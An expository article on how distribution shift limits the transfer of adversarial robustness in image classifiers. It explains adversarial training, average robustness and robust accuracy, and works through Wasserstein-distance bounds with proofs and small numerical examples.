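# How Distribution Shift Limits the Transfer of Adversarial Robustness: Bounds Based on Wasserstein Distances

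## Adversarial robustness and distances between distributions

Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier's answers stay correct when someone slightly alters its inputs to cause an error. It depends on the data as well as the classifier, so the same network can be hard to fool on one collection of images and easy to fool on another. This matters in practice because robust classifiers need a lot of training data, and engineers may take some of it from a source, such as an image generator, whose images only resemble those the classifier will face.

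*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar et al., 2021) proves that a classifier's average robustness cannot differ between two distributions by more than a class-by-class Wasserstein distance between them. This distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. The result connects adversarial machine learning to optimal transport and uses some terms from both.

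### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For images that a network classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search, which found barely visible changes that worked for every network and sample they tried. Random noise does much less harm. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while accuracy was still 51% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable.

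"Smallest" depends on how we measure the size of a change, and such a measure is called a norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make to an image. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. At the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, an attacker may shift every number by about 3% of the brightness range. Shifting all of them by that much gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 length of 1.74 could instead change three of the numbers from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

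Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for why such small changes suffice. If a linear unit has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the change is only ε, but its effect grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands. From the same reasoning they derived a one-step attack, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss (its numerical penalty for a wrong answer). They could also use the attack to quickly generate adversarial examples for training. Training on these cut one digit classifier's error rate under the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

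Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this kind of training into the form that later work mostly follows. Write θ for the network's parameters, L for the loss, x for an input, y for its true label and δ for the attacker's change. Adversarial training then solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E denotes the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack: for the current network, find the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimisation is the training: adjust the parameters so that even this worst change does little damage. In practice each training step runs the attack on a batch of images and then updates the network on the altered images. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and, after each one, pulls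 the input back inside the radius.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss can have many separate peaks inside the radius, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under this attack, which was then a record. Newer networks are still vulnerable to small adversarial changes, and researchers study this vulnerability as a general property of whole families of networks, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

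### Average robustness and robust accuracy

Benchmarks mostly report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under every change within the perturbation radius. For a classifier h, a distribution D and a distance d between inputs, it is

Pr[ h(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The public leaderboard RobustBench lists robust accuracy beside ordinary accuracy for several settings, including CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. It measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that remains the benchmark's standard tool according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). These measurements can overestimate the true robust accuracy, because the attacks may fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

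Sehwag and colleagues prove their theorem about a different quantity. Average robustness has no radius in it. It is the expected distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier does not give the true label:

Rob(h, D) = E[ inf { d(x, x′) : h(x′) ≠ y } ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguished two kinds of measure. One is how often an attacker with a given budget succeeds. The other, average robustness, is how much budget an attacker needs on average, counting zero for inputs the classifier already gets wrong. They also showed that average robustness can have an upper limit that no choice of classifier removes. If the inputs are uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits, any classifier that errs on 1% of them has an average robustness of at most about 117 flipped bits.

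Diochnos and colleagues pointed out a further ambiguity in what counts as an error at the altered input. One can compare the classifier's answer there with its answer at the original input, with the true label of the original, or with the true label of the altered input. The formula above uses the true label of the original. The choice rarely matters for images and small radii, since a change too small to see does not alter what the image shows. It can matter a lot on other problems, and they found that the three versions gave markedly different values for simple logical rules on random bit strings.

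Average robustness and robust accuracy can rank two classifiers differently. For example, suppose the inputs −1, 1 and 3 are equally likely, with −1 in the negative class and the other two in the positive class. Classifier A predicts the positive class above 0, and classifier B predicts it above −0.7. Both classify all three inputs correctly, so the distance from an input to the nearest error is its distance to the threshold.

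| | Classifier A (threshold 0) | Classifier B (threshold −0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to error from −1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Distance to error from 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Distance to error from 3 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Average robustness | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1.5 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.7 puts two inputs 0.7 farther from it and one input 0.7 closer, so the average distance rises. But that one input was already near the threshold, and an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can now cause it to be misclassified. At a radius of 1.5, the ranking by robust accuracy reverses, and B is ahead on both accuracy and average distance. A theorem about average robustness therefore does not translate directly into the robust accuracy reported on a leaderboard.

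### Why robust training needs more data

The search for extra data goes back to a theoretical result in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simple problem with two classes, which are round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions centred at θ and −θ. They set the noise so that a single labelled sample is enough to learn an ordinary classifier that errs at most 1% of the time. Robustness to ℓ∞ changes of a fixed small size ε requires far more samples. About ε²√d are enough, up to a constant factor, but with fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d, no learning algorithm does appreciably better than guessing.

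In the proof, the learner's best estimate of θ after n samples is a point z. When n is small, every coordinate of z is smaller than ε, so an attacker can subtract z from each positive input and add it to each negative one without exceeding the radius. Given those n samples, the shifted inputs have the same distribution in both classes, so no method can separate them.

This result holds for Gaussian clouds but not for every distribution. Schmidt and colleagues gave a counterexample with data at the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where every coordinate is +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of these values before classifying removes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so one sample is again enough. MNIST resembles the cube because nearly all its pixels are black or white, which may be why researchers achieved robustness on it early. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, calls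 the extra samples needed for robustness the "sample complexity gap" and reports that their number depends on the distribution.

Robust classification of photographs seems to need more training data than ordinary classification. In the same 2018 paper, an adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on new images was about 50 percentage points lower, at 47%. Its ordinary accuracy on new images was about 87%, so it was mainly its robustness that failed to generalise. On a larger set of house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

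More data is the obvious remedy, but new real data are expensive because the images have to come from the same distribution as the originals and somebody has to select and label them. Sehwag and colleagues therefore asked whether data from a similar distribution would also help. They call the distribution on which the classifier will be used and judged the target distribution, and any other distribution that supplies auxiliary training data a proxy distribution. A proxy can be another collection of real images, but they were most interested in generative models, which are trained on the few real images available and can then produce as many new ones as needed. They obtained more robust classifiers this way.

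Training on a proxy directly improves robustness on the proxy. Its effect on the target depends on how similar the two distributions are, so we need to measure the distance between them. It helps if this distance is in the same units as the attacker's changes.

### Couplings and Wasserstein distances

Optimal transport provides a way to measure the distance between two probability distributions. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, trace the subject to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of equal volume with the least total effort. The pile and the ditch represent two probability distributions, μ and ν. A plan for moving the sand is a coupling, a joint distribution of pairs (X, Y) in which X follows μ and Y follows ν. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, describe a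 coupling as a randomised policy that gives, for each starting point, the probability of sending material to each destination. The policy needs to be randomised because the material at a single starting point may have to be split between two destinations.

The Wasserstein distance W1 is the smallest average distance between paired points over all couplings:

W1(μ, ν) = min over couplings of E[ d(X, Y) ].

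W2 is the square root of the average squared distance, under the plan that makes this average smallest, so long moves count for more than they do in W1. W∞ is the length of the longest move, under the plan that makes that move as short as possible. For any two distributions, W1 ≤ W2 ≤ W∞.

A small case can be worked by hand. Let μ put probability 1/2 on the point 0 and 1/2 on the point 2. Let ν put 1/4 on 0 and 3/4 on 3. Every coupling is fixed by one number, the amount a of probability that stays at 0, which can be anything from 0 to 1/4. The rest follows from the totals:

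- 1/2 − a travels from 0 to 3, a distance of 3
- 1/4 − a travels from 2 to 0, a distance of 2
- 1/4 + a travels from 2 to 3, a distance of 1

The average distance is 3(1/2 − a) + 2(1/4 − a) + (1/4 + a) = 2.25 − 4a. It is smallest at the largest possible a, which is 1/4, so W1 = 1.25. Pairing the points independently gives a = 1/8 and an average distance of 1.75. The plan with a = 1/4 also minimizes the average squared distance, so W2 = √2.75 ≈ 1.66. W∞ is 3 because every plan moves at least a quarter of the probability from 0 to 3.

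There is a second route to W1, which involves no couplings. Call a function f 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than the distance between the two points at which one evaluates it, that is, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′). Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality says that W1 is the largest difference in mean that any 1-Lipschitz function can show between the two distributions:

W1(μ, ν) = sup over 1-Lipschitz f of ( E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] ), with X from μ and Y from ν.

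Every 1-Lipschitz function f gives a lower bound on W1, because under any coupling the difference in the means of f equals the average of f(X) − f(Y), which cannot exceed the average of d(X, Y). Every coupling gives an upper bound. Chewi and colleagues prove the harder result that the largest lower bound equals the smallest upper bound. In the example, the 1-Lipschitz function f(x) = −x has mean −1 under μ and −2.25 under ν. The difference is 1.25, which is also the average distance under the best coupling.

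W1 is useful for robustness because of duality. If a function is 1-Lipschitz, its averages under two distributions differ by at most the W1 distance between those distributions.

Total variation distance, the more familiar way to compare distributions, is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν assign to the same event. In the example, the difference is largest for the event "the point is 3", which has probability 0 under μ and 3/4 under ν, so the total variation distance is 0.75. Total variation is also a transport cost, with every move costing 1 regardless of its length, so it equals the smallest probability, over all couplings, that X and Y differ.

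If all of μ is on one point and all of ν is on another point a distance r away, the only coupling moves everything by r, so W1 = r. The total variation is 1 because the first point has probability 1 under μ and 0 under ν. As r shrinks, W1 shrinks with it, but the total variation stays at 1 until the points coincide. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, made the same point with two parallel line segments in the plane and applied it to image generators. Real and generated images both tend to occupy thin surfaces in the space of all possible pixel values, and two such surfaces may hardly overlap even when they are very close together. Total variation is then at its maximum regardless of how close they are.

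Conversely, a small total variation does imply a small W1 if both distributions lie within a region of modest diameter D, because W1 is then at most D times the total variation. For CIFAR-10 images, D is large because two images can be up to √3072 ≈ 55 apart in ℓ2. W1 can therefore be as large as 0.55 when the total variation is only 0.01, if the 1% of images that differ between the distributions differ as much as images can.

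## The bound on how much robustness can change between two distributions

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on samples from a proxy distribution and then uses it on the target distribution. Sehwag and colleagues split its robustness on the target into three parts. Write D for the target, Q for the proxy and S for a training set of n labelled examples from Q. Write Ŝ for the distribution that gives each of these n examples equal probability. If training on S produces the classifier h, then

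Rob(h, D) = Rob(h, Ŝ) + [ Rob(h, Q) − Rob(h, Ŝ) ] + [ Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, Q) ].

The equation holds because the extra terms cancel. Rob(h, Ŝ) is the average robustness on the training examples. The first bracket is the change from the training examples to new examples from the same proxy, and the second is the change from the proxy to the target. Averaging over random training sets, and assuming that both changes go the wrong way, gives a lower bound:

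E[ Rob(h, D) ] ≥ E[ Rob(h, Ŝ) ] − | E[ Rob(h, Q) − Rob(h, Ŝ) ] | − | E[ Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, Q) ] |.

The first quantity subtracted is the generalization penalty and the second is the distribution-shift penalty. If a network's average robustness is 1.0 on its training images, 0.7 on new images from the proxy and 0.6 on the target, the penalties are 0.3 and 0.1.

An image generator can help reduce the generalization penalty, the main problem in Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, because it can keep producing new training images. But more images do not bring the generator's distribution closer to the target distribution, so the distribution-shift penalty may remain however many the engineer uses.

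Earlier work had studied the generalization penalty, so Sehwag and colleagues concentrated on the distribution shift. They wanted a bound that depends only on the two distributions. Such a bound holds for any trained classifier, and in principle an engineer could use it to compare proxies before training anything.

### The theorem

Write D|y for the distribution of target inputs whose true label is y, and Q|y for the same thing on the proxy. The conditional Wasserstein distance is the average of the W1 distances between these, with each class weighted by its frequency:

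cwd(D, Q) = Σ over y of Pr[y] · W1(D|y, Q|y).

W1 uses the same distance d as the definition of average robustness. If we measure the attacker's changes in ℓ2, we also measure the moves in the transport plan in ℓ2.

Theorem 1 of Sehwag and colleagues assumes that D and Q have the same class proportions. Then, for every classifier h,

| Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, Q) | ≤ cwd(D, Q).

The bound holds for almost any classifier h. It can be a neural network or a lookup table, accurate or inaccurate, and it need not have been trained on data from either distribution. However, h must output at least two different labels, because otherwise some inputs have no error to move to and their distance to an error is infinite. The two distributions must also have the same class proportions. One class may be more robust than another, so changing their frequencies can change the average robustness even when cwd is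 zero.

For the engineer, the useful half of the theorem is Rob(h, D) ≥ Rob(h, Q) − cwd(D, Q). If cwd(D, Q) is 0.3, a classifier with an average robustness of 0.8 on the proxy Q has an average robustness of at least 0.5 on the target D. If cwd(D, Q) is 0.8 or more, the inequality guarantees nothing, since average robustness is never negative.

### Proof by coupling

For a label y, let r_y(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that h does not label y. Average robustness is the mean of r_y(x) over labelled inputs (x, y). The proof compares each target input with a paired input from the proxy.

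1. Draw a label y, and then draw a pair (x, z) from the optimal coupling of D|y and Q|y. Here x is a target input of class y and z is a proxy input of the same class. The average of d(x, z) over all labels and pairs is cwd(D, Q).
2. Take any input x′ that h does not label y. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′).
3. Choose x′ to be the error nearest to z. The right-hand side becomes d(x, z) + r_y(z). The left-hand side is at least r_y(x), because x′ is an error for x too. Therefore r_y(x) ≤ d(x, z) + r_y(z).
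4. Average over labels and pairs. This gives Rob(h, D) ≤ cwd(D, Q) + Rob(h, Q).
5. Exchange D and Q to get the same inequality in the other direction.

An attacker who starts at x can always go to z first and then follow the best attack on z. The detour adds d(x, z) to the length of that attack.

If there is no nearest error, x′ can be chosen with a distance arbitrarily close to r_y(z), and the conclusion is the same. Step 4 uses the equal class proportions because the labels in the coupling have the target's frequencies, and the mean of r_y(z) is Rob(h, Q) only if the proxy has the same frequencies.

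*An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (Galichon and Henry, 2026) sets out mild conditions on the cost of a move under which an optimal coupling exists, and any norm meets them. Any coupling of the two distributions within each class, optimal or not, gives a valid bound on the change in robustness, and the optimal coupling gives the smallest of these bounds.

Sehwag and colleagues also sketch a longer version of the proof, which gives a different picture of average robustness. Replace every target input by its nearest error, keep its label, and call the resulting distribution D′. Moving each input to its own nearest error is one way of turning D into D′, and its average cost is Rob(h, D). No other plan is cheaper, because every plan must carry an input of class y to some point that h does not label y, and the nearest such point is r_y(x) away. So

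Rob(h, D) = cwd(D, D′).

Average robustness is therefore itself a conditional Wasserstein distance, from the data to their adversarial examples. With Q′ defined in the same way, the theorem follows from a chain of distances between distributions:

Rob(h, Q) = cwd(Q, Q′) ≤ cwd(Q, D′) ≤ cwd(Q, D) + cwd(D, D′) = cwd(Q, D) + Rob(h, D).

The first inequality holds because D′ also consists of errors, but not necessarily the ones nearest to the proxy inputs. The second is the triangle inequality for Wasserstein distances.

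### Proof by duality

Moving from x to z cannot change the distance to a fixed set by more than d(x, z). For each label y, the inputs that h does not label y form a fixed set, so

| r_y(x) − r_y(z) | ≤ d(x, z),

and r_y is 1-Lipschitz. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the mean of r_y under D|y differs from its mean under Q|y by at most W1(D|y, Q|y). Averaging over the classes, with the same frequencies on both sides, gives Theorem 1.

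This proof needs only the easy half of duality, that every 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound on W1. Galichon and Henry state the general dual problem with two functions, φ and ψ. When the transport cost is the distance d, these must satisfy φ(x) + ψ(z) ≤ d(x, z) for all x and z. Taking φ = r_y and ψ = −r_y turns this constraint into the Lipschitz condition above. For such a cost, it is enough to consider pairs of the form (f, −f), and Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, uses this to derive the formula with 1-Lipschitz functions.

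Duality also explains why the bound is often loose. A classifier supplies only one 1-Lipschitz function per class, and we have no reason to expect that function to be the one that best separates the target from the proxy.

### A worked example

Let the inputs be numbers. In the target distribution, the positive class is at 2 and 4, with equal probability, and the negative class is at −2 and −4. In the proxy distribution, the positive class is at 1.5 and 4.2, and the negative class is at −1.5 and −4.2. The two classes are equally common in both distributions.

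The best plan for the positive class moves 2 to 1.5 and 4 to 4.2, an average distance of (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. The other pairing has an average distance of 2.35. The negative class is a mirror image with the same distance, so cwd is 0.35.

A classifier that predicts the positive class above 0 has an average robustness of 3 on the target and 2.85 on the proxy. The difference is 0.15, less than half the bound. One input moved 0.5 towards the threshold and the other moved 0.2 away from it, and these shifts partly cancel in the average robustness but add up in the transport cost.

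Another classifier reaches the bound exactly. It predicts the positive class below −6 and between 0 and 6, and the negative class elsewhere. A positive input can become an error by moving down to 0 or up to 6, so both changes bring it closer to an error.

| | Target | Proxy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive inputs | 2 and 4 | 1.5 and 4.2 | |
| Distance to an error, single threshold | 2 and 4 | 1.5 and 4.2 | |
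| Average robustness, single threshold | 3 | 2.85 | 0.15 |
| Distance to an error, extra thresholds at ±6 | 2 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.8 | |
| Average robustness, extra thresholds at ±6 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.35 |

Since the theorem covers every classifier, it has to allow for this second one, even if nobody would choose it for these data.

### Why the distance must compare class with class

The W1 distance between all target inputs and all proxy inputs, ignoring labels, is simpler but can be zero even when robustness has disappeared completely.

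Suppose the target is the same as in the example, but the proxy has its positive class at −2 and −4 and its negative class at 2 and 4. The proxy then has the same inputs as the target with the labels swapped, so W1 between the input distributions is 0. The classifier with its threshold at 0 has an average robustness of 3 on the target but 0 on the proxy, because it gets every proxy input wrong.

The conditional distance does reflect the swap. The positive class has to move from 2 and 4 to −2 and −4, an average distance of 6, and the negative class has to move equally far in the other direction. The cwd is therefore 6, which easily allows a loss of 3. The coupling proof fails without the labels because an input may then be paired with one from another class, and an error for the partner need not be an error for the input.

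Even a few wrong labels have an effect in proportion to their number. If 1% of each class in the proxy sits in the wrong cluster, cwd is 0.06 and the classifier loses 0.03. For images, a mislabelled picture adds the distance between two classes to the transport cost, even if the picture itself is perfect.

The cwd is at least as large as W1 between the two input distributions, because combining the transport plans for each class gives a transport plan for all the inputs. So even if a generator's images are close to real ones overall, that does not guarantee that the bound in Theorem 1 is small.

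### Mixing real and proxy data

Engineers who have some real data usually combine it with the proxy data for training. Let a share p of the mixture come from the target and 1 − p from the proxy, with equal class proportions throughout. Sehwag and colleagues prove that a classifier's average robustness on the mixture differs from that on the target by at most (1 − p) · cwd(D, Q).

We can turn the target into the mixture by leaving a share p of each class where it is and moving the rest according to the optimal plan. Only the part that moves adds to the transport distance, and it adds (1 − p) · cwd(D, Q). The result also follows without transport, because average robustness is a mean over inputs. Its value on the mixture is p · Rob(h, D) + (1 − p) · Rob(h, Q), which differs from Rob(h, D) by exactly 1 − p times the original difference. In the example, a half-and-half mixture reduces the gap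 from 0.15 to 0.075 and the bound from 0.35 to 0.175.

Sehwag and colleagues say that p is usually very small because there are far more proxy data than real data, so adding the real data hardly changes the bound. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 10 million generated ones, p is about 0.5% if every image is weighted equally.

In their own training, each batch was half real and half generated images, and the real half had a weight of 0.4 in the loss. If we treat this weighting as the mixture, p is 0.4 and the bound falls by 40%. But 40% of the weight then rests on the same 50,000 real images, used repeatedly, so the generalization penalty may rise as the distribution-shift penalty falls. Finding the best ratio requires experiments.

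### How tight the bound is

The banded classifier above reached the bound for one pair of distributions. Sehwag and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Take any target D, any classifier h and any amount ε up to Rob(h, D). Then there is a proxy Q with

Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, Q) = cwd(D, Q) = ε.

The distance must be homogeneous, which means that going a fraction α of the way along a straight line covers a fraction α of its length. All norms have this property.

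The proxy is D with each input moved a fraction α of the way towards its nearest error and its label unchanged. If that error was at distance r, it is now at distance (1 − α)r. No other error can be closer, because by the triangle inequality it would have been closer than r to the original input. Each input's distance to its nearest error therefore shrinks by exactly αr, and the average shrinks by α · Rob(h, D). Setting α = ε / Rob(h, D) makes this loss equal to ε. The average length of the moves is also ε, so cwd is at most ε. By Theorem 1, cwd is at least the loss, so it equals ε.

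For the single threshold in the example, lowering the average robustness by 0.35 requires α = 0.35/3, or about 0.117. The positive inputs move from 2 to about 1.77 and from 4 to about 3.53. The average robustness falls to 2.65, and the transport cost is 0.35.

When α = 1, every input has become an adversarial example with its correct label, and average robustness is zero. An ordinary image network's adversarial examples look just like the originals, so a person could not tell this proxy from the target. A small cwd is enough to remove all of the network's robustness, because it had little to begin with.

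In the theorem, the classifier does worse on the proxy, while an engineer worries that it will do worse on the target. Since D can be any distribution, we can use it as the proxy and construct a target around it. So for any classifier that is robust on its training distribution, there is a nearby distribution on which it loses as much robustness as the bound allows.

But this worst case is specific to one classifier. Let the positive class be at (2, 2) in the plane and the negative class at (−2, −2). Classifier A uses the sign of the first coordinate and classifier B uses the sign of the second, and both have an average robustness of 2 in ℓ2. The worst shift of size 1 for A moves the classes to (1, 2) and (−1, −2). A's robustness falls to 1, while B's stays at 2.

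A training algorithm might avoid the worst case, since the target distribution is not normally chosen to hurt the resulting classifier. Sehwag and colleagues leave open whether some algorithm has an expected robustness gap much smaller than cwd for every pair of distributions. I think this question is interesting only if the classifier must also be robust on the proxy distribution.

Without that condition, a nearly trivial answer is a classifier that alternates between labels in tiny cells. It has almost no average robustness on any distribution, so its average robustness can hardly fall when the distribution changes.

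### A check on Gaussian classes

Nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, so Sehwag and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. They used ten classes, each a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, and robustly trained a four-layer convolutional network on them. They then made proxy distributions by perturbing the mean and covariance of every class, and compared the change in the network's average robustness with the distance between the original and proxy distributions.

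They used W2 for the distance because W1 has no closed form for normal distributions. The bound still holds, since W1 is never larger than W2, but it is somewhat looser. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) covers the formula for W2. The square of W2 is the squared distance between the means plus a term that compares the covariances. If both covariance matrices are diagonal, that term is the sum of the squared differences between the standard deviations.

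The change in average robustness stayed below the W2 bound, as the proof guarantees. It is more useful to know how far below the bound the change is likely to be.

Using W2 instead of W1 need not make the bound much looser. If a class only shifts, every point moves equally far and W1 equals W2. If its standard deviation grows by s in all 128 directions, W2 is about 11.31s and W1 about 11.29s. If the standard deviation grows by s in only one direction, W2 is s and W1 is about 0.80s.

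The direction of the shift matters much more. In 128 dimensions, a random direction runs almost parallel to any given flat decision boundary. Shifting a class by a distance of 1 in a random direction typically changes its distance from the boundary by only about 0.09, while W1 is 1. The bound is then around ten times the actual change in robustness, or more if gains in some classes offset losses in others.

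A guarantee of robustness needs an upper bound on W1, but for photographs the Gaussian formula gives only a lower bound on W2. *Computational Optimal Transport* reports this lower bound, a result of Gelbrich, for any two distributions with given means and covariances.

### Limits on robustness transfer too

Theorem 1 also implies that if no classifier can have an average robustness above c on the proxy, none can have more than c + cwd(D, Q) on the target. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved such a limit for data that a smooth generator approximates.

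The generator g takes a latent vector of d independent standard normal numbers and turns it into an image. It is "smooth" if a small change to the latent vector makes only a small change to the image. In the simplest case, g stretches distances by at most a factor L.

Any classifier of images also divides the latent vectors into classes. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits the probability that a latent vector is far from a given class. If a set has Gaussian probability Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, then the points within distance η of it have probability at least Φ(a + η). With two equally likely classes, at least 95% of latent vectors are within a distance of 2 of the other class, whatever the dimension. A typical latent vector has length about √d, which is 10 when d = 100, so a distance of 2 is fairly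 short.

The generator turns this short move into an image change of at most 2L. The average distance from a latent vector to the other class is at most about 0.80, so the average robustness of any classifier on the generated images is at most about 0.80L. With ten equally likely classes, the same formula gives a bound of about 0.47L.

Real images do not come from the generator, so Fawzi and colleagues assume that the generated distribution is within W1 distance δ of the real one. They show that the limit then rises by at most δ, to 0.80L + δ for two classes. The proof again pairs each real image with a generated one. If the classifier already gives the two images different labels, the generated image serves as the changed version of the real one. Otherwise, the changed version is the image nearest to the generated one that the classifier labels differently. In both cases, the distance from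 the real image to its changed version is at most the distance between the paired images plus the robustness of the generated image.

This argument needs only the ordinary W1 between images, without comparing class by class, because Fawzi and colleagues measure the distance to a changed decision whether or not the original decision was right. When the two clusters in the earlier example swap labels, this distance stays at 3, although every answer is now wrong. Their limit still applies to average robustness as Theorem 1 defines it, which is never larger than their measure. The two are equal on correctly classified inputs, and average robustness counts the others as zero.

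Fawzi and colleagues used a generator with 100 latent dimensions to compute limits on robustness for two image datasets. They found that at least a quarter of CIFAR-10 images must have an adversarial change no larger than 10% of the typical image norm. The corresponding measured figure was 0.2% for an adversarially trained network and 0.02% for an ordinary network of the same type. On photographs of house numbers, the limit was 36%, and the most robust of three networks reached 1.4%.

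These limits are well above the robustness of the networks of the time. They also assume that the images come exactly from the generator, with δ = 0. For real photographs δ is positive, and a generator with a large δ gives no useful limit, however smooth it is.

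## What the bound says about accuracy at a fixed perturbation size

Theorem 1 limits the change in average robustness, but a classifier can have the same average robustness on two distributions and very different robust accuracy at a given radius.

For the classifier with a single threshold at 0, suppose every proxy input is on the correct side at a distance of 0.6. In the target, 90% of each class is at a distance of 0.4 and the other 10% at 2.4, all on the correct side. The average robustness is 0.6 on both distributions, but at a radius of 0.5 the robust accuracy is 100% on the proxy and 10% on the target.

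The cwd in this example is 0.36, but robust accuracy can collapse in the same way when the cwd is tiny. If every proxy input is 0.51 from the threshold and every target input is 0.49 from it, the cwd is only 0.02, yet robust accuracy at radius 0.5 falls from 100% to zero. The cwd alone therefore cannot limit the loss of robust accuracy at an unchanged radius, but it can if we test the classifier on the proxy at a somewhat larger radius than the one that matters on the target.

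### An inequality for robust accuracy

We can use the same coupling to derive a result about accuracy at a fixed perturbation size, which Theorem 1 does not give. Let RA(h, D, ε) be the robust accuracy of h on D at radius ε, and let δ be any positive distance.

1. Draw a target input x and a proxy input z of the same class from the optimal coupling.
2. Suppose that h classifies z correctly under every change of size up to ε + δ, and that x and z are at most δ apart.
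3. By the triangle inequality, any point within ε of x is within ε + δ of z. So h also classifies x correctly under every change of size up to ε.
4. An attacker with radius ε can therefore succeed at x only if an attacker with radius ε + δ succeeds at z, or if x and z are more than δ apart.

Adding the probabilities of these two events gives

RA(h, D, ε) ≥ RA(h, Q, ε + δ) − Pr[ d(x, z) > δ ].

Markov's inequality limits the last term. If a non-negative quantity has mean m, the probability that it exceeds δ is at most m/δ. The mean of d(x, z) is cwd(D, Q), so

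RA(h, D, ε) ≥ RA(h, Q, ε + δ) − cwd(D, Q)/δ.

Like Theorem 1, this holds for every classifier but needs equal class proportions.

Suppose that cwd is 0.05, that the radius of interest is 0.5, and that we choose δ = 0.25. We then have to test the classifier on the proxy at radius 0.75, and we may lose up to 0.05/0.25 = 20 percentage points. A robust accuracy of 70% on the proxy at 0.75 guarantees at least 50% on the target at 0.5. Other choices of δ trade one cost for the other:

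| δ | Radius for the test on the proxy | Largest loss, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 5 |

The best δ depends on how quickly the classifier's robust accuracy on the proxy falls as the radius grows. The result is a guarantee only if that accuracy is a proven lower bound, because AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy, and any overestimate would carry over to the bound on target accuracy.

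The loss of 20 points can occur, for example, if every proxy input is just over 0.75 from its nearest error and 20% of the inputs move towards that error by just over 0.25, while the rest stay in place. The cwd is then just over 0.05. Robust accuracy is 100% on the proxy at radius 0.75, but only 80% at radius 0.5 after the move.

Swapping the two distributions in the bound gives an upper limit. Robust accuracy on the target at a perturbation size of 0.5 is at most the proxy's robust accuracy at 0.25 plus the same 20 points.

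### Robustness on the proxy guarantees ordinary accuracy on the target

With ε = 0, the left-hand side is the ordinary accuracy on the target:

RA(h, D, 0) ≥ RA(h, Q, δ) − cwd(D, Q)/δ.

Robustness is useful even to an engineer who expects no attacks. If cwd is 0.05 and the classifier has a robust accuracy of 80% on the proxy at radius 0.5, its ordinary accuracy on the target is at least 70%. Ordinary accuracy on the proxy gives no such guarantee, because all the inputs might lie very close to a decision boundary.

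*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) proves an inequality of this form in the same way, by coupling and Markov's inequality. The probability of an error on the shifted distribution is at most the probability of an error under attack at radius R, plus μ/R, where μ is an upper limit on the W1 distance. R corresponds to δ, and the paper recommends trying several values of R and keeping the best. For predictors fitted by a certain kind of convex optimisation, it also estimates the error under attack from the training data alone.

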